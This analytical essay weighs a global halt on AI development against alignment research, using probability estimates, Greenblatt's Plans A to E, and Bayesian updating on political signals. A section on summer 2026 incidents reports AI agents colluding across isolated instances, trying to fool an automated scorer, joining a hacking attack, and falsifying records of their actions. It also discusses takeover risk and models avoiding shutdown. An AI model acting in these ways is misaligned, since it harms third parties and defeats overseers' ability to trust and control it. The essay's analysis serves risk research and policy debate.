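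The harm comes from having less time to study each system. Suppose AI would become dangerous after five steps, one a year, and a pause stops all progress for the first two years. Developers then take a step every six months until they are back on the old schedule. They take the fourth step at the end of year four and the fifth at the end of year five, as they would have without a pause. The pause has not delayed dangerous AI, and researchers have had only six months instead of a year to study each of the first three new systems.

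This is close to the worst case. If developers never fully catch up, the pause has delayed the danger, and some researchers would gladly accept a small jump in return for more time overall. Governments can limit both chips and training, as MIRI's draft treaty and the hardwired pause would, or lift the limits gradually. Belrose doubts they would manage a careful phase-out. Her doubt applies most strongly to a halt that fails, because a government that quits an agreement has little reason to follow its timetable for lifting the limits.

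### Power for whoever enforces the halt

Belrose's other objection applies even if a global halt works. She fears that enforcing one would take something like a world government, which could become a permanent tyranny. In a reply to a critic, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if enforcement worked, compared with a 1% to 2% risk from technical alignment failures.

If her figure for tyranny were right, it would be a serious problem even for pessimists about alignment. A halt that cut the risk of misaligned AI from 50% to 10% would lower that risk by 40 percentage points but raise the risk of tyranny by 30 to 40. But her figure seems much too high for a treaty with inspectors. Her critic pointed out that countries have restricted nuclear weapons for decades without creating a world government. The figure would be easier to believe for a new international body with its own army.

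Carlsmith shares some of her concern. Inside one country, he says, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as American aviation officials certify aircraft but don't build them. No neutral body could easily do this between rival powers, so governments may prefer to put all advanced AI into one project or let the strongest country enforce the rules. He also thinks that making sure nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would take frighteningly intrusive surveillance.

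He suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He adds that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power in a company or a government. A failed halt might combine the two dangers. If an agreement brought the best researchers and chips together in one national project and then collapsed, the government that ran the project would be in an excellent position to race.

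### Harm to alignment research

A campaign would use some money and staff that would otherwise have gone to alignment. The loss is small if it hires lawyers, organisers and former diplomats, few of whom would have done technical research. It is larger if experienced alignment researchers leave their work to give speeches. One reader of MIRI's update also wondered whether MIRI's technical staff had the skills for politics. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but thinks it would be a mistake for the field to rely entirely on an international ban.

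A pause could also make alignment research worse. Belrose argues that alignment depends on testing ideas on capable models, and that a pause would leave researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she says, researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and mostly produced theories that later proved of little use. She also expects safety researchers would need government approval for experiments that might make AI more capable, which would slow them down.

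Her argument about old models was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. If governments stopped training today, researchers could still study systems far more capable than GPT-4, and those systems could do some of the research. Her critics also doubt that researchers can learn much about alignment from experiments on well-behaved models, because training may only have taught the models to play a pleasant character.

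### An off switch and plans for a disaster

A campaign that doesn't get a halt may still get the "off switch" that MIRI wants as a fallback. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Governments would need a register of advanced chips, inspectors who know how to check data centres, and a law that lets officials stop a dangerous training run. They could build these without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because they would only be deciding to make a halt possible.

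The United States already has part of an off switch, as it showed in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend its best models. But that order covered one company, and the United States can't shut down AI in China.

Preparation matters most if something goes badly wrong. MIRI wants to have precedents and policies ready in case a major AI disaster, short of extinction, alarms politicians. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a disaster in the next few years. If governments would then agree to a halt in time 10% of the time without preparation and 30% of the time with it, preparation adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a halt. (I made these figures up, but the gain would be large compared with a total of 3% to 15%.)

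Governments sometimes adopt old proposals after a shock. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and included surveillance powers that Congress had refused to grant in the 1990s. The danger is that legislators in a hurry may pass whatever is ready, including its worst parts.

Even a failed agreement can be useful later. In 1928 fifteen countries signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war, and dozens more eventually joined. By 1941 many of them were fighting each other. But prosecutors at Nuremberg relied on the pact in 1945 when they charged German leaders with waging aggressive war.

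### Radical demands and moderate rules

Campaigners sometimes argue that asking for a ban makes weaker rules look reasonable. Social scientists call this a positive radical flank effect. But people who dislike the radicals might also come to dislike the moderates.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical aims and used either peaceful or radical tactics, depending on the version a participant read. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.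 Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

| | Support for the moderate group when the other group was peaceful | When the other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both the gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied, so the effect was real but small. Participants seem to have found the moderate group less extreme by comparison and identified with it more. The radicals lost support, and support for the wider cause didn't change.

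Radical aims, on the other hand, had no significant effect on any attitude to the moderate group in the climate experiment, and didn't increase support for the moderate group in the animal rights one. This is the most important result for AI, because MIRI promotes a radical aim, a global halt, with books, briefings and draft treaties. So the experiments don't support the idea that MIRI's demand for a halt makes milder rules more popular.

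Just Stop Oil's protests in November 2022 provided a test outside the laboratory. Its members climbed onto the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examined how support changed for a more moderate group, Friends of the Earth. According to an early report by Social Change Lab, which ran the study, 1,415 people answered the same questions before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

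But they didn't become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though that could easily have been chance. There were also weak signs that people who already disliked the climate movement moved further away from it. The protests overlapped with a UN climate summit, and people who followed climate news closely that fortnight probably heard more about everything, so we can't be sure that Just Stop Oil caused the rise.

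A later study, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, concluded that the group had won a lot of media attention without turning the public or policymakers against Britain's climate targets. The protests' effect on support for the wider movement was less clear.

These results may carry over poorly to AI. Before the motorway protests, 87% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Probably far fewer people could name two AI safety groups and say how they differ. Participants in all these studies also thought about both groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast sharper. Opponents of AI regulation would try to blur that contrast by treating everyone who wants rules as part of one movement. Greater sympathy for a moderate group also does not guarantee votes for a moderate law.

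Pollsters could test the argument directly for AI by asking half of a sample about a global halt before asking about mandatory safety tests, and asking the other half only about the tests. The British poll of January 2025 can't provide this test because the same people were asked both questions.

### After the pause letter of 2023

The pause letter asked AI companies to stop training for six months, but none of the leading ones did. Elon Musk, who signed the letter in March 2023, announced a new AI company that July. Researchers who studied existing harms, such as biased algorithms, complained that the letter distracted people from those harms. That argument continued for years between groups that might have supported some of the same laws.

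But governments paid much more attention to AI after the letter. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. The next month the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration in Britain that recognised a risk of catastrophic harm from AI.

It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and GPT-4 eight days earlier, and either might have alarmed governments without the letter. MIRI credits the change in the debate partly to ChatGPT and describes public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as pivotal. Bengio had signed the letter, and Yudkowsky wrote his *TIME* article in reply to it, so the letter probably had some influence through them.

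The same caution applies to the letter's possible harms. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his government has been hostile to AI regulation. Anyone who thinks the letter led to the order should also consider whether it helped provoke this hostility, although the election, lobbying and competition with China are more obvious causes. The campaign failed without doing much harm, mainly because no company paused. For the same reason, it can't be used to test Belrose's claims about overhangs or brain drain.

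### Campaigns that fail cheaply

A donor or campaigner can ask these questions before supporting a plan. They matter most to people who think alignment has a reasonable chance without a halt.

| Question | Fails cheaply | Leaves damage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind if rivals refuse? | Limits start only when the other major powers accept them | The most careful country or company stops alone |
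| What remains if there is no halt? | Chip registers, trained inspectors and emergency powers | Nothing, because campaigners rejected every smaller step |
| What happens to chips during a pause? | Their production is limited too, and the limits end gradually | Companies stockpile chips until a fixed date |
| Who holds the new powers? | Several bodies, for a limited time | One project that both builds AI and enforces the rules |
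| What do campaigners predict? | Probabilities, with a list of what would change their minds | Certain disaster by a certain date |
| Who supports it? | Politicians from more than one party | One party, or one famous politician |
| Who works on it? | Mostly people who wouldn't have done alignment research | The best alignment researchers |
| How do they protest? | Peacefully | With threats or violence, which cost them support |

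By these standards, Sanders's bill is riskier than MIRI's treaty, because it would pause advanced AI in the United States before China had agreed to anything, and because both sponsors who unveiled it come from the American left. A law that only created an off switch would be safer than either. Officials could still abuse that power, so the law would need an expiry date and a court that could overrule them.

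## Combining the estimates

The table combines the four probabilities for two imaginary forecasters, a pessimist about alignment and a critic of the halt. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Pessimist | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| H: governments sign in time | 5% | 5% |
| D: the halt holds, if signed | 50% | 20% |
| E: it ends safely, if it holds | 60% | 60% |
| A: timely alignment, if there is no lasting halt | 1% | 30% |
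| Success by way of a halt | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Success without a lasting halt | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Total chance of a good outcome | 2.5% | 30.3% |

The pessimist thinks the halt route is about one and a half times as likely to succeed as alignment, while the critic thinks alignment is about fifty times as likely to succeed as the halt route. Both give governments a 5% chance of signing, so arguing about Trump and Xi would not address their main disagreement.

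### Where the ranking flips

The two routes are equally likely when P(H)P(D)P(E) equals [1 − P(H)P(D)] × A. Solving for A gives the flip point:

A = P(H)P(D)P(E) / [1 − P(H)P(D)]

For the pessimist, the flip point is 0.015/0.975, or about 1.5%. Anyone who accepts the pessimist's other numbers should consider the halt likelier if they put A below 1.5%, and alignment likelier if they put it above. With the critic's numbers for the halt, the flip point is about 0.6%.

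The pessimist's ranking is fragile. The halt loses its lead if H alone falls below 3.3%, D alone below 33% or E alone below 39%. The threshold for D is a problem for anyone who wants a very long halt, because a thirty-year halt seemed only 10% to 20% likely to hold. With D at 15%, the flip point for A falls to about 0.45%. A pessimist who thinks that alignment has a 1% chance now, and that the world needs thirty years to do better, should therefore rank alignment first. Yudkowsky could avoid this conclusion by putting A well below 0.45%, which he probably would.

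The critic's ranking is much harder to overturn. With A at 30% and E at 60%, the chance of a lasting halt would have to exceed one in three. Even if a signed agreement had a 50% chance of holding, governments would have to be 67% likely to sign one.

The estimates above were 3% to 15% for an agreement by the end of 2031, about 50% for a ten-year halt holding, and 5% to 30% for A. With E at 60%, the flip point is between 0.9% and 4.9%, so even its highest value is just below the lowest estimate for A. The halt is likelier only if nearly everything favours it, for example if H is 15%, E is 90% and A is 5%. A later deadline would help the halt, because a 15% chance of an agreement in five years becomes about 28% in ten, which raises the flip point to nearly 10%. However, researchers would also have longer to solve alignment.

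So the dispute is mainly about A. Reasonable changes to the other three inputs move the flip point between roughly 0.5% and 10%, while estimates of A range from below 1% to well above 50%. The details of the halt determine the ranking only for someone whose estimate of A is in the low single digits of percent.

However, ranking the halt second is no reason to oppose it. The critic thinks humanity has a 30% chance without a lasting halt and a 60% chance with one, so the critic should accept a lasting halt if offered one.

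### Total odds and extra effort

A donor also can't decide what to fund from the ranking alone. Raising A by one percentage point is worth as much as raising H by 3.3 points under the pessimist's estimates, and by 16.5 points under the critic's.

If the pessimist had $10 million to give away, a campaign would use it to raise H from 5% to 5.4%, which adds 0.12 points to the chance of a good outcome. A research group would use it to raise A from 1% to 1.2%, which adds almost 0.2 points. The pessimist should therefore fund the research, even though the halt is the more likely route.

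The critic could end up favoring a campaign for a halt. If AI companies already pay for most of the useful alignment research, another $10 million might raise A only from 30% to 30.05%. If hardly anyone is lobbying for a halt, the same money might raise H from 5% to 6.5%. The campaign then adds 0.09 percentage points and the research 0.05, so the critic should fund the campaign even though a halt has a 1% chance of happening and lasting.

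Nobody knows the effect of $10 million on either probability, and it would change as the money was spent. The first few lobbyists probably achieve more than the hundredth. A large donor should therefore give each million to whichever route would gain more from it, which may mean funding both.

### When one route changes the other's odds

In these examples, research affects only A and campaigning affects only H. In practice, research can also make a halt more likely, and a campaign that wins only a mandatory waiting period between models still gives researchers more time.

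The next table starts from a forecaster who puts H at 5%, D at 50%, E at 60% and A at 15%. All the changes are invented.

| | H | E | A | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 15% | 16.1% |
| Research that affects only A | 5% | 60% | 16% | 17.1% |
| Research that also helps a halt | 6% | 62% | 16% | 17.4% |
| Campaign that affects only H | 8% | 60% | 15% | 16.8% |
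| Campaign that also buys researchers some time | 8% | 60% | 16% | 17.8% |
| Both, with their side effects | 9% | 62% | 17% | 19.0% |

Of the 1.6 points the campaign adds, only 0.7 come from the halt it called for. The other 0.9 come from the one point it adds to A.

A halt that collapses could lower A instead. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the AI Futures Project's scenario, discusses the objection that a race after a broken deal would be much faster and more dangerous than a race with no prior deal. It replies that speed may not be a major cause of the risk.

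The formula misses this problem because it uses the same value of A whether an agreement collapsed or never existed. The critic sees a 4% chance that governments sign a halt and it then fails. If the collapse cut A from 30% to 15%, it would lower the overall probability by 0.6 percentage points, twice the 0.3 points that the critic gains from the chance of a lasting halt. The critic should oppose the agreement if a collapse would lower A by more than 7.5 points. The pessimist can ignore the objection, because an A of 1% can fall by at most one point. This may be why the two camps react so differently to a risky treaty.

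### Carlsmith's case for doing both

In a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith defended working on both routes. He argues for restraint on the grounds that alignment may take longer than an unrestrained race would allow. Anyone who accepts that this is realistic but still rules out slowing down is in effect saying, he writes, that if it happens "our plan is to die".

He argues similarly for alignment research, saying that technical work decides the outcome in some realistic futures, both with and without a slowdown. This work can also strengthen the case for restraint. Even a few extra years could help a lot, because he expects researchers to solve the easiest remaining problems first.

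An invented example shows how this works for a forecaster who doesn't know how hard alignment is. It assumes, as before, that a lasting halt is more likely if alignment is hard.

| | Alignment is fairly easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is our world | 40% | 60% |
| A | 60% | 2% |
| E | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of a lasting halt | 1.5% | 4% |
| Success by way of a halt | 1.4% | 2.0% |
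| Success without a lasting halt | 59.1% | 1.9% |

Averaged over both worlds, alignment has a 24.8% chance of success and the halt has a 1.8% chance, so this forecaster considers alignment much more likely. But almost all of that difference comes from the world where alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, the halt is slightly more likely to work, and giving up on the halt would leave a 2% chance of survival.

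Carlsmith also says that a long shot should be judged by "the expected value of marginal effort, not the overall probability of success". He adds that showing one plan is unlikely to work doesn't show that another would help more. This applies both to campaigners who have given up on alignment and to critics who dismiss a halt as hopeless and assume that their own research is therefore the better use of money.

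He is right about the field as a whole, at least for anyone who isn't nearly certain how hard alignment is. His argument is weaker as advice to a single organisation.

### The case for concentrating on one route

Dividing the money makes sense only if each route gains something from a small amount, and political campaigns may not. A campaign with too few staff to reach most senators might have no effect, even if one five times as large might get the law changed.

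Suppose a campaign has no effect until it has spent $50 million, and then raises H by five points. Research raises A by 0.2 points for every $10 million. Using the pessimist's other inputs, $50 million adds about 1.5 points if it all goes to the campaign and about 1 point if it all goes to research. Split evenly, it adds only 0.5 points, because $25 million is too little for the campaign to have any effect. These numbers are invented too, but a donor who believes in this kind of threshold should fund one route rather than split the money.

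Organisations also have different strengths. MIRI has a famous founder, a bestselling book and a draft treaty, and its leaders think they have run out of promising technical ideas. It can campaign for a halt full time while Anthropic and others do alignment research, so the field will still be pursuing both. On Carlsmith's view, MIRI would be making a mistake only if it persuaded everyone else to campaign full time too.

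Conflicting messages are also a problem. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out that people who call alignment nearly hopeless and people who call it achievable may cancel each other out, because politicians who hear both can decide that the experts don't know what they are talking about. The post suggests that everyone compromise by working hard on alignment and slowing AI down as far as possible, without talking much about a complete shutdown, which it gives "almost zero chance". MIRI would be unlikely to accept this compromise because it wants a shutdown.

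One reader objected that a person's strategy doesn't depend only on the odds of disaster. Someone very pessimistic could still expect governments to make things worse, which in the formula means a low D or E. Someone fairly optimistic could still want governments to end the race, which means an E well above A.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

The formula distinguishes only two kinds of world, one with a lasting halt and one without. In October 2025, Greenblatt proposed a finer scale of five plans, ordered by how much political will each needs.

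| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | Spend about ten years on safety while AI develops slowly under control |
| B | The US government | Secures a lead of one to three years for a concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | Spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then hands the work to AI systems |
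| D | A small team inside a company | Reduces the risk as far as it can with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | There is hardly any safety work to build on, so the priority is to create political will |

The 7% and 75% AI takeover risks given earlier are his estimates for Plans A and E. Although the risk is much lower under Plan A, he thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said safety researchers had focused too much on optimistic scenarios. He thought it reasonable to work on the desperate ones "because that's where a lot of the risk lives".

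This can be sensible given his 7% estimate. If a world like Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and worlds like Plan D have a 40% chance (both figures are invented), removing the entire 7% risk in the Plan A world would lower the total risk by only 0.35 points. Cutting the risk in the Plan D worlds by a single point would lower it by 0.4 points.

This is a good argument about where to do safety work, but it doesn't show that people should stop trying to create political will. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.68 points, because the risk is 68 points higher under Plan E. A donor would again need to know how much that shift costs.

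The later roadmap summarised in *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains how a responsible company might carry out Plan C, this time with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company improves its AI until the system could automate both AI research and safety work if it were trustworthy. Then it pauses and spends most of its lead trying to make the system trustworthy. Finally, it hands control of further development to the AI, keeping a little of the lead so the AI doesn't have to rush either.

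The roadmap, which is a rough draft, calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan and says that companies will probably behave much less reasonably than the plan assumes. It also recommends that the company use its AI to make Plans A and B more likely, for example by inventing better ways to verify a treaty or by demonstrating the dangers to governments. Work on a low-will plan can therefore help bring about a high-will one.

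Greenblatt's scale also shows that A is an average over very different worlds. Suppose that, without a halt, the leading company is equally likely to be careful, which would give alignment a 30% chance, or careless, which would give it 10%. A is then 20%. A campaign that raised the chance of a careful leading company from 50% to 60% would raise A to 22% without making a halt more likely.

Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project each have a Plan A. The two are easy to confuse because both involve about ten years of international cooperation, and Zvi Mowshowitz names Greenblatt among the people behind the AI Futures Project's plan. Greenblatt's Plan A is one of five levels of political will, and the 7% risk of takeover applies to it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the *AI 2040* scenario, which Scott Alexander calls "a wish list" on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's 15% risk of total catastrophe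 applies to that scenario.

### Common errors

With the same standard for both routes, the pessimist's estimates make a halt one and a half times as likely as alignment. Many people instead compare a signed halt with perfect alignment. The pessimist could then set the 5% chance of a signature against, say, a 0.1% chance of a method guaranteed to work on every future AI, and conclude that a halt is fifty times as likely. Critics make the opposite mistake when they count one careful company's success as alignment.

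Another mistake is to assume that one route must succeed if the other fails. On the pessimist's numbers, there is a 97.5% chance that neither works. Alignment wouldn't become easier if a halt were proved hopeless, and proof that alignment is hopeless wouldn't make China sign a halt agreement. Both routes could also succeed, since solving alignment is one way out of a halt.

False precision is harder to avoid, because multiplying guesses produces decimals. The pessimist's 1.5% and 1.0% look different, but suppose H could just as easily be 2.5% or 10%, and A 0.5% or 2%. The halt leads in three of the four combinations, so if the two guesses are independent, the pessimist should be only 75% confident in the ranking, even before doubting D and E. A fair summary of that forecast would be that both are around 1% or 2% and the halt is probably ahead.

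## Events that should shift the comparison

The usual way to decide how far a summit or an accident should change the estimated chance of a halt is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then something happens that is three times as likely if a halt is coming as if it isn't. The forecaster multiplies the odds by three and gets 3 to 19, which is a chance of 3/22, or about 14%.

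An event's multiplier matters more than how dramatic the event is. Another speech by a leader about keeping AI under human control has a multiplier close to one, because almost any leader would give it, so the estimate should stay at 5%.

If an event would raise the estimate, its absence should lower it. Suppose the chance of seeing the event by a certain date was 30% if a halt was coming and 10% if not. If the date passes without the event, the odds of a halt are multiplied by 70/90, and a 5% estimate falls to 3.9%. People tend to forget these small reductions, so their estimates drift upward.

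Multiplying also goes wrong when the first event already makes the second likely. If the United States and China signed binding limits on training, they would almost certainly exchange inspectors soon afterwards, so the inspectors' arrival would add very little evidence.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on hacking exercises. A setup mistake made some of the exercises impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to contact one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

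Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI between them, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. The investigators say that the text notes every important removal.

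There is less public information about the other incidents. News broke in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, in June and opened non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "obviously unacceptable", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. When OpenAI paused training in September, the Associated Press reported that its agents had also probed US government sites that summer. Probing a site does not necessarily mean breaking into it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

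### Predictions about warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could change policy. Many people who hope for a halt are relying on one. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* argues that political feeling could change very quickly if an AI system terrified American and Chinese officials. Its author wants to prepare governments to shut everything down within weeks of such an event rather than years.

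Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used COVID-19 as a counterexample to the idea that a warning shot would make governments respond adequately. Governments did far less afterwards than they needed to to prevent a worse pandemic. He and Yudkowsky repeated the argument in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, published by If Anyone Builds It. Few scientists do experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and the benefits have been small, yet governments didn't ban those experiments even after a pandemic that some people blamed on a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares said it wouldn't surprise them if humanity reacted to a large AI scare "minimally, unseriously, or in a way that ends up backfiring disastrously".

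A reader of Soares's essay objected that one failure doesn't prove governments are hopeless, since they have acted forcefully against other threats. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Iraq. The United States overthrew its government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people inside governments were ready for it.

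People have to interpret an incident before it can warn them of anything. The essayist Gwern writes that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that one person may see a warning in what another considers a minor bug.

How people interpret an incident depends on what they believed beforehand. In the stag hunt described earlier, holding back made sense only if a leader thought that building superintelligence first carried a risk of at least 33%. To move a leader from 5% to 33%, an incident would have to be 9.5 times as likely if AI is that dangerous as if it isn't. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which people who disagreed about AI risk named the findings that would change their minds. The most important was an evaluation showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would have raised the sceptics' estimate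 of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics would have been treating it as strong evidence, since their estimate would have risen tenfold, but a president who moved from 0.1% to 1% would still be far below 33%.

### How the response compares

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, whose authors favour a halt, lists the conditions for an incident to lead to effective action. The incident has to happen early enough to be useful, and it has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and want less AI as a result. A workable policy has to be ready.

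The Hugging Face attack meets some of these conditions very well. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, so nobody could blame human hackers. The attack surprised specialists, including one of the investigators. But it didn't kill anyone or interrupt any service that most people use, and the facts came out in pieces between July and September.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. When Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, he began by quoting the agents' messages to one another, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office gave the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the reason for the bill. But Sanders had been trying to stop new data centres since March, so he needed little persuading.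 Ten House members from both parties also cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their request is better evidence of a change, though they are a small share of the House's 435 members.

The US government refused binding limits. After his September meeting with Xi, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Bessent was treating dangerous AI as a reason to build more of it, which is a mild form of the backfiring that the doubters expected.

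The table applies Bayes' rule to three views of warning shots, for a reader who thought them equally likely before July. The values in the middle column are invented.

| View | Chance of a response like the one in 2026 | Confidence in the view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shots bring binding limits within months | 10% | 10% |
| They bring proposals and pressure, and binding limits come years later, if at all | 60% | 60% |
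| They bring little except statements | 30% | 30% |

The incidents count against the most hopeful view and slightly against the most cynical one. They are weak evidence against both, because the hopeful view assumed a prepared government and an event frightening enough to alarm it, and because the new Congress hasn't met yet. If pressure does build slowly, though, a halt may come too late for anyone who expects dangerous AI by 2028.

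The reaction should raise the chance of a halt only a little. If it was 1.3 times as likely in a world heading for a halt as in one that isn't, a 5% chance of a halt becomes about 6%. The earlier range of 3% to 15% already reflects how governments behaved in 2026, so a forecaster who starts from that range shouldn't count the same events again.

### Signs about a halt

The strengths below are rough judgements. A strength of 2 means the observation is twice as likely if the outcome is going to happen than if it isn't, and a strength of 1/2 means it is half as likely. The examples start from a 5% chance that governments sign a halt by the end of 2031 and a 50% chance that a ten-year halt would hold.

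| Observation | Strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China accept binding limits on training, even loose ones | 10 | Signing rises from 5% to 34% |
| Each country's inspectors test verification in the other's data centres, and it works | 2 for signing, 2 for holding | Signing rises to 10%, holding to 67% |
| Candidates win national elections after promising to negotiate a halt | 3 | Signing rises to 14% |
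| Somebody trains a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing | 1/2 | Holding falls to 33% |
| Developers in several more countries reach the frontier | 2/3 | Holding falls to 40% |
| Armed forces build their plans around the next generation of models | 1/2 | Signing falls to 2.6% |

Binding terms would be the strongest sign that a halt is becoming more likely, because a government that accepts them gives something up. No government has accepted any so far. After the Shenzhen meeting, China's foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even binding limits wouldn't make a halt more likely than not, because two governments could sign loose ones and go no further.

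A verification trial would be informative partly because it could begin before anyone agreed on a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that working verification has helped bring about past agreements. Much of the equipment is unfinished, but inspectors could start counting chips immediately. The paper also describes a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check what it was doing. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A trial should count for much less if nobody on either side tries to cheat.

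The November 2026 midterm elections were a partial example of electoral consequences. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres. Casar called the results an "early tremor" of a bigger political earthquake (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

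These votes are weak evidence about a halt. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that much of the anger was about data centres. The campaign money is hard to interpret too. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, backed 48, and 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway. A law would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. About a hundred people came to a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters that month to demand a US-China treaty against superintelligence, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. A senator losing a seat for opposing a treaty would be much better evidence than any of this.

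More efficient training would use up a treaty's safety margin faster. If efficiency tripled every year, a sudden tenfold gain would cut how long a 100-fold margin lasts from 4.2 years to 2.1. A successful large training run spread over many small sites would also be a bad sign for a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together across sites, and inspectors would then have to watch far more buildings.

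A halt is harder to keep when there are more developers, because all of them have to obey. If each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all do is 59% with five developers and 35% with ten.

Military dependence on AI is already growing. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes the Maven Smart System, which an estimated 80,000 American personnel use to analyse sensor data and find targets. Adding language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from earlier image-recognition software. This alone is only weak evidence against a halt, because a halt would let armies keep the models they have. The evidence would be stronger if generals told Congress that they couldn't defend the country without the next generation of models.

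### Signs about alignment

The examples in this table start from a 15% chance of solving alignment in time without a lasting halt.

| Observation | Strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish predictions of how a much more capable model will behave before anyone trains it, and they are right | 3 | Rises to 35% |
| Outsiders trace a serious failure to its cause in training, and the fix works on later models | 2 | Rises to 26% |
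| Independent groups repeat a company's alignment results on other companies' models | 1.5 | Rises to 21% |
| A company finds that a model it had trusted for months was hiding misaligned aims | 1/3 | Falls to 6% |

Successful prediction deserves the most weight because it answers the pessimists' main objection, that methods which work on weak models will fail on strong ones. But the predictions have to be specific, because a researcher who predicts only that a model will sometimes deceive people is almost certain to be right. Ten independent predictions that each had an even chance of coming true would all succeed by luck only once in 1,024 attempts.

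METR has called for the kind of investigation in the second row. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to find out whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. That could take months. If a company only trained the behaviour away without learning where it came from, people would have very little reason to raise their estimate.

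Replication at other companies would be weaker evidence, because most companies train their models in similar ways, and a method could work on all of them today and still fail later. But it would rule out the possibility that the first company had been lucky or had chosen tests that favored its method. The automated research that Anthropic published in August would be a good result to replicate first.

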